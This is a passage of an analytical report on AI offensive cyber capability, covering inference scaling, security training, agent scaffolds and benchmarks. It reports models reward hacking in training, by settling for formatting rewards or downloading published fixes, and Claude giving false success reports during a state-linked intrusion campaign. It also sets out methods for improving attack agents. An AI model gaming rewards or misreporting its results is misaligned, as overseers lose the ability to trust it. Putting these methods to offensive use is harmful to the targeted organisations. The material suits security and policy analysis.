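The formula also assumes that someone can recognise a success. An exploit that gives the attacker control is easy to recognise, but a report of a possible flaw may be a false alarm, and a thousand searches can produce more reports than anyone has time to check. Reverse engineering has the same problem. Spence and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra, with no safeguards or budget limit, solved 99.2% of the 262 compiled programs at least once in four attempts, but on 69 of them it produced both right and wrong answers, and telling them apart required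 the test's private grader. A reliable check also helped the models in AISI's own token curves, because the scaffold showed them whether they had completed the task.

The third assumption is that failed attempts have no consequences. Nobody reacts to failures on The Last Ones, so a model can fail 21 times and try again. Now suppose that each failed attempt has a probability d of alerting a defender, who then shuts the attacker out for good. However many attempts the attacker is willing to make, the chance of ever succeeding is only:

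p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With d at 50%, a model that succeeds in one run out of ten gets in about 18% of the time, and a model that succeeds in seven out of ten gets in about 82% of the time. The weaker model can no longer close the gap with more runs. This limit matters less to a criminal who will take any victim and can move on to the next network than to a spy who needs a particular one. It also matters much less for vulnerability discovery and exploit development, because an attacker can usually do both on a private copy of the software, where nobody notices the failures.

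### Whether cheap tokens buy parity

In its July report, AISI compared each open model with a closed model of roughly similar ability on its narrow tasks. The costs per task cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Model | 100-million-token range run | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | about $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about $85 | $12.50 |
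| DeepSeek V4-Pro | about $1.19 | $0.28 |

These are the developers' advertised prices, and AISI ran the open models through other providers, so real costs may differ. On tasks a weaker model can already do reliably, V4-Pro did the same work as Opus 4.5 for about a forty-fifth of the price. This makes such attacks cheaper to run in bulk, but it doesn't show that V4-Pro can do anything Opus 4.5 can't.

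On harder tasks, the price per run determines how low a model's success rate can be before repeated runs stop being worth the money. If a model completed The Last Ones in seven out of ten runs at $85 a run, the same $85 would buy 71 runs of V4-Pro. V4-Pro would then need a completion rate of only 1.7% per run to have the same 70% chance of finishing at least once. GLM-5.2, at $92 for two runs, would need about 45%. V4-Pro's price could therefore make up for a very large difference in skill, but only if the model can finish the range. AISI reports no completed run by either model, and ten runs are too few to tell 1.7% from zero. V4-Pro also usually stopped earlier than Sonnet 4.5, which is a bad sign because a model that gets stuck on the same step every time gains nothing from more runs.

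A model with cheaper tokens can still cost more per success, because weaker models often use more tokens. On Cybench, Kassianik and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 cost $1.16 per solved challenge and V4 Flash $1.45, even though V4 Flash's tokens are cheaper. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 Codex Max completed the most checkpoints on ten capture-the-flag challenges while using fewer tokens than several models that scored much lower. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) compared two configurations, Medium and XHigh, on reproducing known flaws in the Linux kernel. XHigh succeeded on 56 and Medium on 47, yet XHigh cost less per case once failures were included, $4.0 against $4.7.

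On protected programs without source code, spending on the weaker models achieved very little. Among the public versions of the models that Spence and colleagues tested, GLM-5.2 cost an average of $26.60 per program and fully solved none of the 262. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost only $0.50 per program and solved two. GPT-6 Astra cost $13.50 per program and solved 149 of the 181 for which it produced a gradable result. It refused most of the other programs.

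So a weaker model can plausibly match a stronger one by using more compute on short tasks that have a clear check, that it already solves some of the time, and that it can retry in private. Many capture-the-flag exercises meet these conditions, as does much of the search for memory flaws, though none of these studies directly tests repeated searching for such flaws. The hardest exploits don't meet them as long as the weaker model's success rate is indistinguishable from zero. Intrusion into a defended network doesn't either, because failed attempts there have consequences.

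*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) reports similar results on general benchmarks. It estimates that a model with a tenth of the training compute needs about 25 times as many run-time tokens to reach the same score, although the token counts in its example, 1.6 million and 111,300, differ by a factor of only about 14. Each token also takes less compute on a smaller model, so the increase in run-time compute may be smaller still. Beyond a certain run-time budget, however, scores level off, and extra tokens no longer make up for less training. In a comparison of two open models released together, the larger one gained more from each extra token on the harder benchmarks, while the smaller one gained as much or more on the easier ones.

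## Training models for security work

Running a model longer helps little with a task it almost never solves. Training can help more because it changes the model's parameters, which can raise the chance that each attempt succeeds. Developers of specialised models normally start from an existing base model, either their own or an open-weight one, and so skip the first and longest part of training. They then train it for security work in up to three steps.

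### From reading to practice

The oldest step is to train a general model further on documents about security flaws and attacks, still by predicting the next token. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) call the resulting "knowledge models" mature and widely available. One they name is Foundation-Sec-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. Such a model can analyse a security problem, but the documents tend to describe the attack that worked and omit the failed attempts before it, so training on them prepares a model poorly for carrying out attacks itself.

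The next step is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning on solved tasks. Another model, called the teacher, attempts security tasks in a sealed environment. The developer records every command and its output, keeps the runs that were confirmed successes, and trains the new model to act the same way in the same situation. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) did this with capture-the-flag challenges. After training on only 486 recorded runs, its open-weight models beat strong baselines by up to 9.9% on three sets of challenges. Imitation takes little compute, but the new model learns only from solutions that the teacher could find.

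Reinforcement learning needs no recorded solutions. The model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a typical version, which the Chinese electronics company used on a family of general models. The model makes 16 attempts at each task. In the simplest case a success earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, and each attempt then gets a score called its advantage:

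advantage = reward − average reward of the 16 attempts

If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. The rarer the successes, the larger the advantage of each one. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in successful attempts and lowers it for those in failed attempts. If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, so Xiaomi filters out these groups.

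### The crash as a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a checker that is accurate, cheap to run and hard to fool. Few kinds of professional work have one, but Zhuo and colleagues point out that an exploit either succeeds or fails, and a program can check the result. Security also has plenty of practice material. Xiaomi trained its models to reproduce known flaws because OSS-Fuzz, the Google service behind CyberGym, supplies tens of thousands of confirmed examples, more than are available for any other security task. This training closely resembles what CyberGym tests.

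A crash alone is not enough proof of success, because a complex C or C++ program may crash in dozens of ways and the model is supposed to find a particular one. CyberGym tries to rule out the others by checking that the same input doesn't crash the repaired program, but this doesn't always work. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, audited all 1,507 tasks and found that in 22.4% of them the description, the repair and the program versions did not all fit the original crash. They examined one full run by Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which passed 85.3% of the tasks, but only 78.8% when they required evidence that it had triggered the intended flaw. In one case the input crashed a different part of a font library and passed only because the repaired version happened to include a fix for that too. An AI model made most of these judgements, so the figures are approximate.

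An error of six or seven points is tolerable in a test score but worse in training, where every wrong verdict rewards the wrong behaviour or punishes the right one. Xiaomi therefore compares the type and location of each crash with those in the original report, and tells the model in the task description what both should be. This check takes almost no compute and, unlike an AI judge, always gives the same verdict on the same crash. It can still be wrong because, as Ding and Wu note, one flaw can cause crashes in different places, and two flaws can crash the same function.

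Models also learn to earn rewards without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and gave it a small reward for each well-formed tool call. In early experiments with harder challenges, the models tended to settle for these formatting rewards and stop improving. When Xiaomi's models were given a program to repair, they sometimes downloaded the published repair. Xiaomi had a separate agent search the training environments for such shortcuts and kept closing them until the agent found no more. After that, confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts. Reward hacking is especially awkward in security training because finding an unplanned way past a checker is close to the skill the developer wants.

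### Hard tasks, remembered answers and long intrusions

A group of attempts that all fail teaches the model nothing, which limits what a weak model can learn. If it solves a task in 1% of attempts, a group of 16 has about a 15% chance of containing a success. At 0.1%, the chance is under 2%, and the developer pays for nearly all of those attempts without improving the model. The Llama study therefore used only easy challenges, after finding that difficult ones harmed training.

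Rewards for partial progress ease this problem. *Mastermind* (2026) trains a planner, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, to propose strategies that a separate, unchanged model carries out. The planner first learns by imitation how to change strategy after a failure. It then gets rewards for the milestones each attempt reaches, so some attempts in a group can score higher than others even when none triggers the flaw. The 260 CyberGym tasks used for training don't overlap with the 200 used for testing, though both sets consist of the same kind of task.

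Hard tasks are also scarce. Zhuo and colleagues explain that records of complex attacks on real systems are hard to get, partly because publishing them raises ethical problems, and that labelling flaws takes expert time. They add that most agents have not learned to use specialist security tools and rely on ordinary commands and search instead. 360's private store of vulnerability data could be useful if it contains difficult cases that nobody else can train on.

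The public flaws have the opposite problem, in that a model may remember them. Even if it does not, practising on them teaches a narrower skill than discovery, because the task description tells the model what to look for. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that, in the original CyberGym paper, an agent running on GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.4% of the flaws with a description and 3.5% without one. In the CyberGym paper's open search for new flaws, 759 crashes on repaired programs led to only nine confirmed, previously unknown flaws.

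Long intrusions are the furthest from this kind of training. Xiaomi's training attempts averaged roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, while AISI allows 100 million for one run through its simulated company network. One such run could use as many tokens as 700 to 900 of Xiaomi's attempts, though the two may count tokens slightly differently. Zhuo and colleagues think cyber ranges would make good training environments because the outcome is measurable. They are probably right, but each outcome would take a lot of computation to produce. In February 2026 they called the training of agents in security environments "underexplored", and in June *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026) left reinforcement learning for long, multi-step exploit work to future research.

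### GLM-5.3, a new model on an old base

The Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that Z.ai kept GLM-5.2's base model and made all of the improvement through post-training. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) confirms that both models have the same 753-billion-parameter design. Nobody outside Z.ai can check that the base model is the same, but if it is, the pair comes unusually close to a controlled comparison of two amounts of post-training.

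Z.ai gave the model many more environments to practise in, and made them more varied. Agents built copies of developers' workstations, modelled on real software projects, and wrote tasks for them, some of which took days. Constellation Research quotes Z.ai as wanting tasks that look "more like real units of expert work". DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes one in which the model had to find out why a training pipeline had slowed down, speed it up, and prove that the output was no worse. An automatic grader counted as valid only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one. Z.ai also split the records of long attempts into compressed segments so that the model could learn from tasks too long to handle whole.

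These are Z.ai's own scores, with the two strongest American models on its list:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, two hours | 29 tasks | 105 tasks | 181 tasks | 216 tasks |
| ExploitGym, six hours | 39 tasks | 130 tasks | 247 tasks | 293 tasks |

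The model card labels Anthropic's column Claude Fable 5, but KrASIA and several other outlets name Mythos 5, so it is unclear which model got these scores.

GLM-5.3's lead of less than one point on CyberGym means little, because many of the tasks are faulty. Z.ai also set no time limit and put the agent inside the task's own container. The exploit tests are more informative. GLM-5.3 completed 3.6 times as many ExploitGym tasks in two hours as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai says both use the same base model. It still completed only 58% as many as Anthropic's model, and that share fell to 53% with a six-hour limit.

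The exploit scores have problems too. Z.ai used 869 tasks instead of the 898 in the published benchmark, and it adjusted the timing for how fast each model produces text. It describes this set-up only for GLM-5.3 and two Chinese rivals, so the American models may have been tested under somewhat different conditions. For ExploitBench, the card gives a milestone score but not how often GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution. According to KrASIA, Z.ai acknowledges that the model is better at finding and confirming flaws than at deeper exploitation or complete operations.

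### What "emergent" means here

Z.ai calls GLM-5.3's security skill "emergent" and says it "developed faster than we expected". Reports differ on how much of the skill was planned. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. KrASIA reports that Z.ai did not train it as a dedicated security model, and that the skill appeared as Z.ai expanded reinforcement learning on software work. DeepLearning.AI's account is consistent with both. It says Z.ai deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws but did not aim for such a large gain in building exploits.

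If so, the result partly supports each side of the dispute. It supports 360's side because a Chinese developer more than tripled its exploit successes without a larger model or a new round of general training. A country that can't afford many enormous training runs can therefore still improve the models it has. The cost may not be prohibitive. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger of its two models, which has about a trillion parameters, and only 4% of the training tasks were about security.

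Supporters of scaling can answer that the exploit skill came, at least in part, from general software work, as their first premise predicts. GLM-5.3's programming scores rose along with its security scores, from 46.2 to 66.9 on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks. Nobody had to write down an expert's method for building exploits. Reinforcement learning is also a way of using compute, and Xiaomi used thousands of processors to apply it to a base model that was already very large.

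It's hard to say how much programming practice and security practice each contributed, because Z.ai increased both together. Repeating the training from the same starting point without the security tasks would help separate their effects. If exploit scores rose almost as much, most of the gain would have come from general practice. Z.ai has the means to run this comparison but, as far as its model card shows, has not published one. GLM-5.3 is strong evidence that post-training matters a great deal, but much weaker evidence that security training in particular does.

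### Whether a smaller specialist can beat a larger generalist

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test of security training in *CyberFactory*. They trained Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters, by imitation alone. The teacher followed a written procedure for analysing flaws: inspect the code, explore candidate inputs systematically, check the evidence, and revise. The finished model, OpenAegis, learned to work in much the same way without being given the procedure. Across its test runs, it compiled programs with a memory-error detector 1,795 times, compared with 155 for Qwen 3.5 before this training.

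With one hour per task and the same scaffold for every model, CyberGym scores were:

| Model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 (the base model) | 397 billion | 29.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 43.3% |
| Kimi K2.7 | 1 trillion | 51.7% |
| OpenAegis | 397 billion | 58.1% |

So a specialist beat general models about 2 and 2.5 times its size. It also beat GLM-5.2, the model Yang and colleagues used to test the written procedure, by nearly 15 points.

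However, the training tasks came partly from OSS-Fuzz and ARVO, a public collection of reproducible flaws, and CyberGym takes all its tasks from the same two sources. The paper's description of its training data does not mention removing CyberGym's flaws, so OpenAegis may have been trained on some of the test tasks. The change in how it works suggests that it learned more than answers. But Yang and colleagues tested it only on CyberGym, and leave "equally rigorous" tests of its other skills to future work.

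The test's time limit also favours quick work. GLM-5.2 scored 43.3% in this test and 77.2% in Z.ai's own, which had no time limit. Part of what OpenAegis learned may be how to reach an answer within an hour, which is useful to someone paying for the time but differs from the ability to solve harder problems.

Results for much smaller models are narrower still. The CTF-Dojo models were both trained and tested on capture-the-flag challenges. Zhuo and colleagues report that VulnLLM-R beats general reasoning models at detecting flaws in code, but it too was trained for that task. None of these studies shows a security-trained model beating a much larger general one at a kind of work absent from its training, such as going from crash inputs to a full browser exploit or an intrusion. 360's argument depends most on this kind of result from specialised training.

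### The laboratories' own cyber editions

American laboratories also offer models for security work under restricted access. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using their most capable models for exploits. A special edition may outperform the ordinary model because the developer trained it further on security tasks, or only because the developer taught it to refuse fewer requests. The two can look the same to a customer, because a refused task counts as a failure.

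If such editions are much more skilled than the ordinary models, that would be evidence from the best-equipped developers that specialisation improves even the strongest base model. Their existence is not evidence either way if they only refuse less. To find out, a tester would have to compare the special edition with the ordinary model after switching off the ordinary model's safeguards.

OpenAI's browser-exploit comparison, described earlier, is the closest thing to such a test. In it, the general GPT-5.6 Sol beat what was apparently the cyber edition, which suggests that the main benefit of OpenAI's edition is fewer refusals. But one test is weak evidence, and the edition may be better at defensive tasks that the test didn't cover. The comparison also isn't evidence about Google's cyber edition, which might combine extra training and fewer refusals differently.

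### What training adds to a stronger base

Specialised training may matter less as base models improve, since a strong general model already knows much of what that training teaches. On CyberGym, OpenAegis gained 28.5 points from a weak start, while GLM-5.3, which started at 77%, gained only 7.3. This difference is weak evidence for the idea, because GLM-5.3 had little room left to improve. The share of the distance to 100% that each model closed is a fairer comparison.

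| Training | Test | Before | After | Share of the distance closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to OpenAegis | CyberGym, one hour | 29.6% | 58.1% | 40% |
| GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 | CyberGym, no limit | 77.2% | 84.5% | 32% |
| GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 | ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 40% |
| GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 | ExploitGym, two hours | 3.3% | 12.1% | 9% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | DeepSWE (programming) | 48.7% | 65.7% | 33% |
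| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | DeepSWE (programming) | 58.4% | 72.6% | 34% |

On this measure the gain hardly shrinks. The last two rows are the best comparison, although they concern programming, because Xiaomi trained a smaller and a larger model in the same way and gave them the same test. Training closed about a third of the distance for each. The smaller model narrowed the gap somewhat but still scored below the larger one, though well above the larger model's score before training.

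The exception is ExploitGym, where GLM-5.3's successes rose the most in relative terms but it still failed nearly nine tasks in ten. Some of those tasks may be impossible, but most of the possible ones are probably still too hard for it. Training might help a stronger base model more on tasks this hard, although nobody has yet shown this for exploits. Reinforcement learning needs at least occasional successes to build on, and a stronger base would sometimes succeed at tasks where a weaker one always fails.

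The leaders can use specialised training too. A developer that trains a weaker model for security can overtake a stronger model that has had no such training, as OpenAegis did, but it is much less likely to stay ahead once the stronger model's developer does the same.

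## Organising agents into a system

The leaders can copy specialised training, so 360's case depends heavily on organising agents well. This changes what information the model gets, which tools it has, how long it keeps working and who checks its results, but not the model's parameters. It costs little compared with training, and much of the software is free to download, so a group without the best chips can do it well. It's less clear how far good organisation can make up for a weaker model.

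### What each part supplies

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) found that most published systems still use a single agent, and that multi-agent systems most often have a planner that breaks the task into steps and other agents that carry them out.

The planner's job is to keep the system working towards its goal. A lone agent's context fills up with the output of its latest commands, and the agent can easily spend hours on a minor lead. A planner reads only short reports from the other agents, so it can notice when a lead has produced nothing useful and assign that agent to a different one.

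Specialist agents are usually copies of the same model with different instructions and tools, so they add no knowledge the model lacks. Using them can still help because instructions that name the right tool and procedure can prevent mistakes, each copy starts with an empty record, and several copies can work at once.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, and a long intrusion or code search produces far more. Shared memory is a set of notes stored outside the model, so they remain when the scaffold clears the record. The notes also let one agent build on what another has found.

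Conventional tools do fast, exact and repetitive work that language models do slowly and unreliably. A fuzzer runs a program on a huge number of varied inputs and records which ones crash it. Static analysis searches the code for risky patterns without running it. Both are much older than language models and don't need them, though a model can suggest which code to test and interpret the results.

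Repeated attempts are of little use without a verifier to separate real results from mistakes, for example by running an exploit again or having a fresh agent check a report. The most reliable checks depend on what the program actually does. A verifier that is only another copy of the same model may well repeat the original error.

Shahriar and colleagues conclude that the offensive power of many such systems comes from the scaffold rather than the base model. But they partly mean that the base model often refuses the same task when asked directly. As with the laboratories' cyber editions, fewer refusals can be mistaken for more skill.

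*Teams of LLM Agents Can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence that dividing the work helps. In its system, HPTSA, a planner explored a website, and a manager then sent in agents that each specialised in one kind of web flaw. The team did up to 4.3 times as well as a single agent. This result is now mostly of historical interest. The figure comes from the most favourable comparison, on a small set of flaws, and the models of 2024 lost track of long tasks much sooner than current ones, so they had more to gain from a planner.

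### ARTEMIS against ten professionals

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared scaffolds on a real network. Ten paid professionals and several AI agents looked for weaknesses in a large university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets. The professionals worked for up to ten hours. Valid findings earned points for their severity and for how hard they were to find and exploit.

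ARTEMIS is the team's own scaffold. It has a supervisor that can start any number of sub-agents, and a triage module that checks findings before submission. ARTEMIS writes new instructions for each sub-agent's task. To keep going for hours, it divides the work into sessions, summarising its progress and clearing the record between them. It ran up to eight sub-agents at once, and about three on average.

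The table gives each agent's total score and the number of professionals it beat. Codex is OpenAI's coding tool, and CyAgent is a simpler, single-agent scaffold.

| Scaffold | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | 53.2 points, beat 5 of 10 | 95.2 points, beat 9 of 10 (several models took turns as supervisor) |
| Codex | 38.6 points, beat 2 of 10 | no run |
| CyAgent | 19.4 points, beat none | 23.6 points, beat none |

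The GPT-5 column is the cleaner comparison because the model, instructions and virtual machine stayed the same. GPT-5 scored 2.7 times as much in ARTEMIS as in CyAgent. Three more scaffolds found nothing. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, so their results don't measure their skill. Incalmo, a multi-agent system that follows a rigid graph of tasks, stalled during early reconnaissance, which shows that a system can do worse with a bad plan than with none.

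But the scaffolds also differed in how long they worked. Codex stopped on its own in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, while ARTEMIS used all ten hours that counted. Some of ARTEMIS's advantage therefore comes from extra run-time compute. Codex scored 73% as much as ARTEMIS in about a thirtieth of the time. Running Codex repeatedly for ten hours might have closed the gap, or it might have found the same easy flaws each time. Lin and colleagues favour the second view, since the simpler scaffolds mostly reported what an automatic scanner would find and then stopped pursuing the larger goal.

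Lin and colleagues designed both ARTEMIS and the points system, which deliberately rewards technically complex findings. On severity alone, GPT-5 scored 29 in ARTEMIS, 26 in Codex and 12 in CyAgent, so ARTEMIS's lead over Codex comes mostly from the complexity of the flaws it found rather than their severity.

Comparing across the ARTEMIS row is less safe. Lin and colleagues attribute the 42-point gap to Sonnet 4's better knowledge of security, but the higher-scoring version used Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents and five models from three companies, including Sonnet 4, as supervisors. In CyAgent, where Sonnet 4 replaced GPT-5 and nothing else changed, the score rose by only 4.2 points. Perhaps Sonnet 4 does much better with a good scaffold, or perhaps the mixed supervisors account for most of the gap. Each version was run only once, so luck could also explain a good part of the difference.

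This study gives some support to 360's claim. Sonnet 4 scored lower than GPT-5 on Cybench, the set of capture-the-flag challenges, when both ran in CyAgent (35% against 45.9%), but on the university network, ARTEMIS with Sonnet 4 doing most of the work easily beat every GPT-5 system. However, these were all leading American models, and two of the supervisors were larger or more expensive than Sonnet 4. A fair test would compare a clearly weaker model in ARTEMIS with a clearly stronger one in Codex, with the same budget for both.

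On Cybench, GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the challenges with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. The lack of a clear gain makes sense if a scaffold adds planning and persistence but not knowledge. A capture-the-flag challenge is one small, self-contained problem, while a network of 8,000 machines offers far more leads than a single record can hold. ARTEMIS could assign a sub-agent to each promising lead and pursue them all at once, whereas one of the professionals noticed a vulnerable server and never went back to it.

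ARTEMIS also made mistakes that the professionals avoided. Running on GPT-5, it submitted 11 findings, but only six were valid, while most of the professionals submitted no false findings. It handled graphical interfaces badly and missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found through a graphical interface. Nobody was really defending the network, since the IT staff knew about the test and approved actions that they would normally have blocked. False starts therefore set the agents back much less than they would an attacker.

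The GPT-5 version cost $18.21 an hour and the mixed version $59, close to the $60 that Lin and colleagues give for a professional. Over the ten hours that counted, that is about $30 and $66 per valid finding. Lin and colleagues also released ARTEMIS for anyone to use. A lagging country can therefore have a good scaffold as soon as someone publishes one, but so can everybody else, so an advantage from published software alone will not last long.

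### Combining different scaffolds

Different scaffolds may succeed on different tasks even when they run the same model. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) tested this on 33 Cybench challenges. All the scaffolds ran alias2-mini, a mid-range model from Alias Robotics, where most of the team works.

| Set-up | Solved, of 33 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
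| Claude Code | 15 | $5,122 |
| Codex | 15 | $1,713 |
| GCAI | 10 | $1,279 |
| CAI | 7 | $727 |
| All four, in separate runs | 17 | $8,841 |
| All four at once, without communication | 17 | $7,322 |
| All four at once, with shared notes | 19 | $5,480 |

With the same model, the best scaffolds solved about twice as many challenges as the worst. Budget again explains part of the difference, because CAI stopped each run at $10 or 100 turns. A fifth scaffold, tested separately, solved 10 challenges, including one that none of the other four had solved.

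The evidence that teamwork helped is weaker than the total of 19 suggests, partly because each set-up had only one run. In an earlier test under different limits, alias2-mini solved 16 of the same challenges when given three attempts, so four scaffolds did only slightly better than three attempts. The two extra solves with shared notes probably had little to do with the notes. GCAI finished first on seven challenges both with and without communication, and Claude Code and Codex on four each. Only CAI improved, from two to four, and it neither read the notes nor added to them.

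Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe the shared-notes system as 27% better than Claude Code at a similar cost. Codex is a more useful comparison, since it solved as many challenges as Claude Code for a third of the price. The full team solved four more challenges than Codex and cost about $3,800 more. These costs are doubtful, however, because an appendix table in the paper lists a total of only $3,312 for the four separate runs.

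The team thinks the choice of scaffold might matter less with frontier models, so that organisation adds less to them, or it might matter even more on tasks hard enough to stretch them. Much of 360's argument depends on which is right, because organisation narrows the gap between models only if it helps the weaker one more.

### Conventional tools and nine planted flaws

The largest public test of systems that combine language models with conventional tools was the AI Cyber Challenge, which the American defence research agency DARPA concluded in August 2025. In the final, seven teams' systems had to find and repair planted flaws in open-source software without human help. Team Atlanta won with about 393 points, ahead of Trail of Bits with 219 and Theori with 211. Together, the systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws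 that the organisers hadn't planted.

This is good evidence that such systems can find and repair flaws in real code at a modest price, but much weaker evidence about what the language models contributed. Lin and colleagues class Atlantis, the winning system, among "complex AI-based fuzzers", and a good fuzzer finds many flaws without a language model. Every team also combined its models and tools in its own way, so a team's score can't be divided among the parts of its system.

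Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, tried that division on a very small scale. They wrote a program of about 550 lines, planted nine flaws in it, each of a different kind, and searched it with a team of agents running on a model with only 1.2 billion parameters. The full system also had hand-written patterns for spotting risky code, hand-prepared test inputs, a step that cleaned up the findings' labels, and a detector that reports memory errors while the program runs. It found all nine flaws in about four minutes on an ordinary laptop.

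Riegler and colleagues then removed the patterns, the prepared inputs and the tidying step. Without them, the same model triggered none of the nine flaws in the same program. It identified the right line for two and the right type for only one. Its attempts at test inputs included placeholder text and commands that broke off halfway.

One reading is that the system matters more than the model. A tiny model that could do almost nothing alone became part of a system that found everything. Someone who assessed only the model would have seen almost no danger, and a rule that restricted only powerful models would not have applied to this system. On this reading, 360 is right to invest in the system around the model.

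On the other reading, the weak model was hardly involved. The tools did the job in its place, and organisation didn't make it capable. The prepared inputs and the patterns, together with the error detector, account for seven of the nine finds. The only flaw credited to the model's own reading of the code was also found by another part of the system. The experiment therefore compares conventional tools with and without the human knowledge that makes them work.

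The second reading fits the details better. Riegler and colleagues also adjusted the system over five versions against these same nine flaws, so its perfect score doesn't show how well it would do on unfamiliar code. They acknowledge this and don't claim that systems matter more than models. It would help a lot to run the full system without a language model, and the stripped-down system with a much larger model.

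The first reading is still partly right, because a flaw is equally useful to an attacker whether a model or a fuzzer found it. If 360 has better tools and more expert knowledge than its rivals, its system could find flaws that a stronger model in a plain scaffold misses. But that advantage would come from decades of ordinary security work, which American companies have also done.

### Knowing where to look

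Some of the most striking claims for small models come from tests that show them only the flawed code. AISLE's claim about the flaws Anthropic had showcased rests on one such test, from April 2026, in which AISLE extracted the relevant code for the models. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight models tested detected the most prominent example, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. One of them uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters for each token and costs $0.11 per million tokens. Another small model worked out the core of a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. The models' ranking changed completely from one task to the next.

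The obvious objection is that AISLE did most of the searching itself when it chose the code. Large projects have thousands of functions, and nearly all of them are sound. As an invented example, suppose that one of a project's 10,000 functions has a serious flaw, and that a small model always recognises it but also raises a false alarm on 5% of the sound functions. The model scores 100% when it is shown only the flawed function, but if it searches the whole project, it raises about 500 false alarms that somebody has to check. A model that also recognises the flaw but has a false alarm rate of 0.1% would raise about ten. Both models would score 100% on the isolated test, although the second is far more useful.

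The ARTEMIS study provides some direct evidence on this point. Lin and colleagues took four flaws that professionals had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and gave its GPT-5 version hints at five levels of detail, with up to two hours per attempt. It found three of the four flaws with the most detailed hints. At the two vaguest levels, it found its target in only one of eight attempts, and it often submitted something minor and moved on. Because it found every flaw at some level, Lin and colleagues conclude that it struggled more to recognise what was worth pursuing than to carry out the technical work. There was only one attempt per flaw and level, but the pattern supports the objection. So does the earlier CyberGym result, in which the success rate fell by more than half when the agent had no description of the flaw.

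AISLE's *System Over Model* responds to this objection with nano-analyzer, a tool that runs small models across a whole codebase, so nobody has to pick out the suspicious parts first. AISLE says the tool detected the same FreeBSD flaw in repeated tests, even with the model that uses 3.6 billion parameters per token. It also reports new flaws that FreeBSD's maintainers have confirmed. These are better evidence than detecting the known flaw again, because nobody could have tuned the tool to find them.

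A system doesn't always need a strong model to choose where to look, because it can sometimes look everywhere instead, and cheap models make this affordable. But AISLE sells security work, so it is not a neutral source, and the price per token leaves out the time people spend on false alarms.

A verifier could remove many of those false alarms by trying to trigger each suspected flaw, but writing the triggering input is harder than noticing suspicious code. The 1.2-billion-parameter model couldn't write one for any of the nine planted flaws, even though it had pointed to the right line for two. It seems sensible to have small models search everywhere and a stronger model or a fuzzer check what they report. This would reduce the strong model's work, but a country without a strong model would still need good tools or many skilled people to do the checking.

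### Agent systems in real attacks

Attackers have already used organised agents against real targets. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude against about thirty organisations and broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. Claude's reports of success were sometimes false, so the attackers, like other users of agents, had to check its results.

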